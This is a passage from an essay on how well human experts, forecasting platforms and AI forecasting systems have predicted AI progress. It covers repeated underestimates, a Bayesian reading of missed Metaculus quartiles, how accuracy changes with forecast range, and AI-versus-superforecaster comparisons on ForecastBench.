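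Half of all outcomes should be above the median, so a result above it in the LEAP rows doesn't mean the distribution failed. Nor does it mean that every panellist was wrong. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A score that surprised the median expert may therefore have been unsurprising to a large minority.

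The widest misses were in mathematics. Todd cites the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, in which the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Confirmation could take years, but if the proof holds, AI solved the problem about 28 years before the median date. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027, so it would fall in the earliest 7% of his distribution. LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help, by 2040. The announcement hardly contradicts that forecast, because the forecast didn't specify how much of the 60% fell in 2026.

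### One error or many

Nearly all of these misses are in the same direction. Astral Codex Ten reports that some forecasting experts see them as one correlated failure. On this view, AI capabilities rise together, so a crowd that underestimated progress between 2022 and 2026 would have been wrong on dozens of questions at once, and the next few years could bring the opposite error. Others suspect the forecasting method. Good forecasters usually start from historical rates and adjust a little, which may work badly where progress follows the growth of computing power and data.

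Todd's account of his own errors partly supports the second view. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, when on a logarithmic scale it equals a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both habits at the end of 2025.

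Forecasters who correct for earlier underestimates may still not correct enough. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay from early 2026, gives a median of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon at the end of that year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. The author had deliberately forecast above the long-run trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but within about a month considered the forecast too low.

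The errors have repeatedly been in the same direction, which is evidence that forecasts of benchmark scores over one to three years have underestimated progress. It is harder to judge how much this applies to forecasts of when general AI will arrive, since a system can saturate a mathematics benchmark and still be unable to assemble a model Ferrari.

### What one missed quartile shows

In August 2025, Metaculus's forecast for weakly general AI had a lower quartile of 9 January 2026, which meant a 75% probability that no such system would arrive by then. The date passed without a recognised system.

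A sceptic might have given the milestone only a 5% chance of arriving by that date. That forecast gave a 95% chance of an uneventful January, compared with 75% under the other forecast, so the evidence favours the sceptic by about 1.3 to 1. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should now give the sceptic's a probability of 56%.

The older median of January 2026, which The Decoder reported in 2023, is a slightly better test. Its likelihood ratio is 0.95 to 0.5, which would raise a prior of 50% to 66%. The two ratios can't be multiplied, because they concern the same event and nearly the same date.

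Long-range forecasts have hardly any track record. As of 2023, only eight of Metaculus's yes/no questions had scorable forecasts made five years before resolution. The next results from the 2022 tournament are due in 2030. So far, the Forecasting Research Institute has found practically no correlation between people's accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions and their views on risks by 2100. Accurate forecasters were spread across the range of opinion, so selecting the best short-term forecasters doesn't favor a particular view of those risks.

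### Does accuracy fall with distance?

In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav studied how quickly forecasts get worse as the date gets further away, using about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, an older and less formal site. All the forecasts were on resolved yes/no questions and were made between a day and ten years before the answer. The Metaculus data were successive values of the community prediction.

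Across all forecasts, accuracy was almost unrelated to how far ahead the forecast was made. Taken at face value, this means a forecast for eight years ahead is as accurate as one for next week. The correlation between the Brier score and the time remaining was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. When whole questions were compared, the correlations were −0.01 and −0.05.

Within a single question, however, later forecasts were generally better than earlier ones. Both findings can be true if people ask different kinds of questions about different periods. Questions about next week tend to concern events that could go either way, such as a vote or a court ruling. Questions about a distant year often concern something that changes slowly or is very unlikely, so they are easy to get right however far ahead the forecast is made. An AI milestone with an even chance of arriving by 2030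 is harder to forecast, so the within-question result is the better guide to it.

niplav also tried to find the horizon at which forecasts become no better than guessing. For Metaculus, the average horizon within questions came out as 4.4 years with one type of curve and about 5 × 10²⁰ years with another, which is a good illustration of why nobody should extrapolate these data. The essay itself expects long questions to lose their advantage over periods of decades, where small accidents have time to grow and less information is available.

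### Forecasts by AI systems

AI systems now make forecasts too, and they have caught up quickly on short-term questions. At the end of 2024, Metaculus compared the best of 44 programs with the median of ten professional forecasters. The program trailed by 8.9 points, down from 11.3 the quarter before, though neither the gap nor its narrowing was statistically significant. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, ranked programs above the public and below the best forecasters. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated 31 points for the best systems and 36 for top professionals, and predicted parity in about six months. By the autumn, according to the same blog, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary questions.

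Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that superforecasters still ranked first overall on ForecastBench, the leading test, in April 2026. On questions taken from prediction markets, they led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8. The superforecasters had answered only once, in mid-2024, while the AI systems answered different questions later.

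The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, adjusts for this by estimating how hard each question was. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that this reduces the penalty for a bad forecast on a hard question and the credit for a good forecast on an easy one. The adjustment is sensible, but it relies on a statistical model, and a direct contest would give a plainer answer. Good Judgment's objection is fair despite its commercial interest in the outcome, though the gap at the top is small either way.

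This is only weak evidence about forecasts of distant dates. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that the questions ForecastBench has resolved so far are mostly short-range ones with plenty of data. AI forecasters have also made the same error as humans about AI itself, and adding AI forecasts to a pool of human ones won't cancel an error that both make. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

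Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that instructing a system to adopt the view that AI will progress quickly doesn't help, because the system then raises every AI estimate without working out what the view implies. Systems tested about a year earlier were also clearly worse at conditional questions, such as LEAP's question about the year of AGI.

Ideally, researchers would remove all knowledge of recent events from an AI system and have it forecast them, so that they could score decades of predictions in an afternoon. But it is hard to ensure that nothing about the later period has leaked into the training data. A system trained only on older text would also have much less to learn from, so a poor result might reflect the missing text more than how far ahead it had to forecast.
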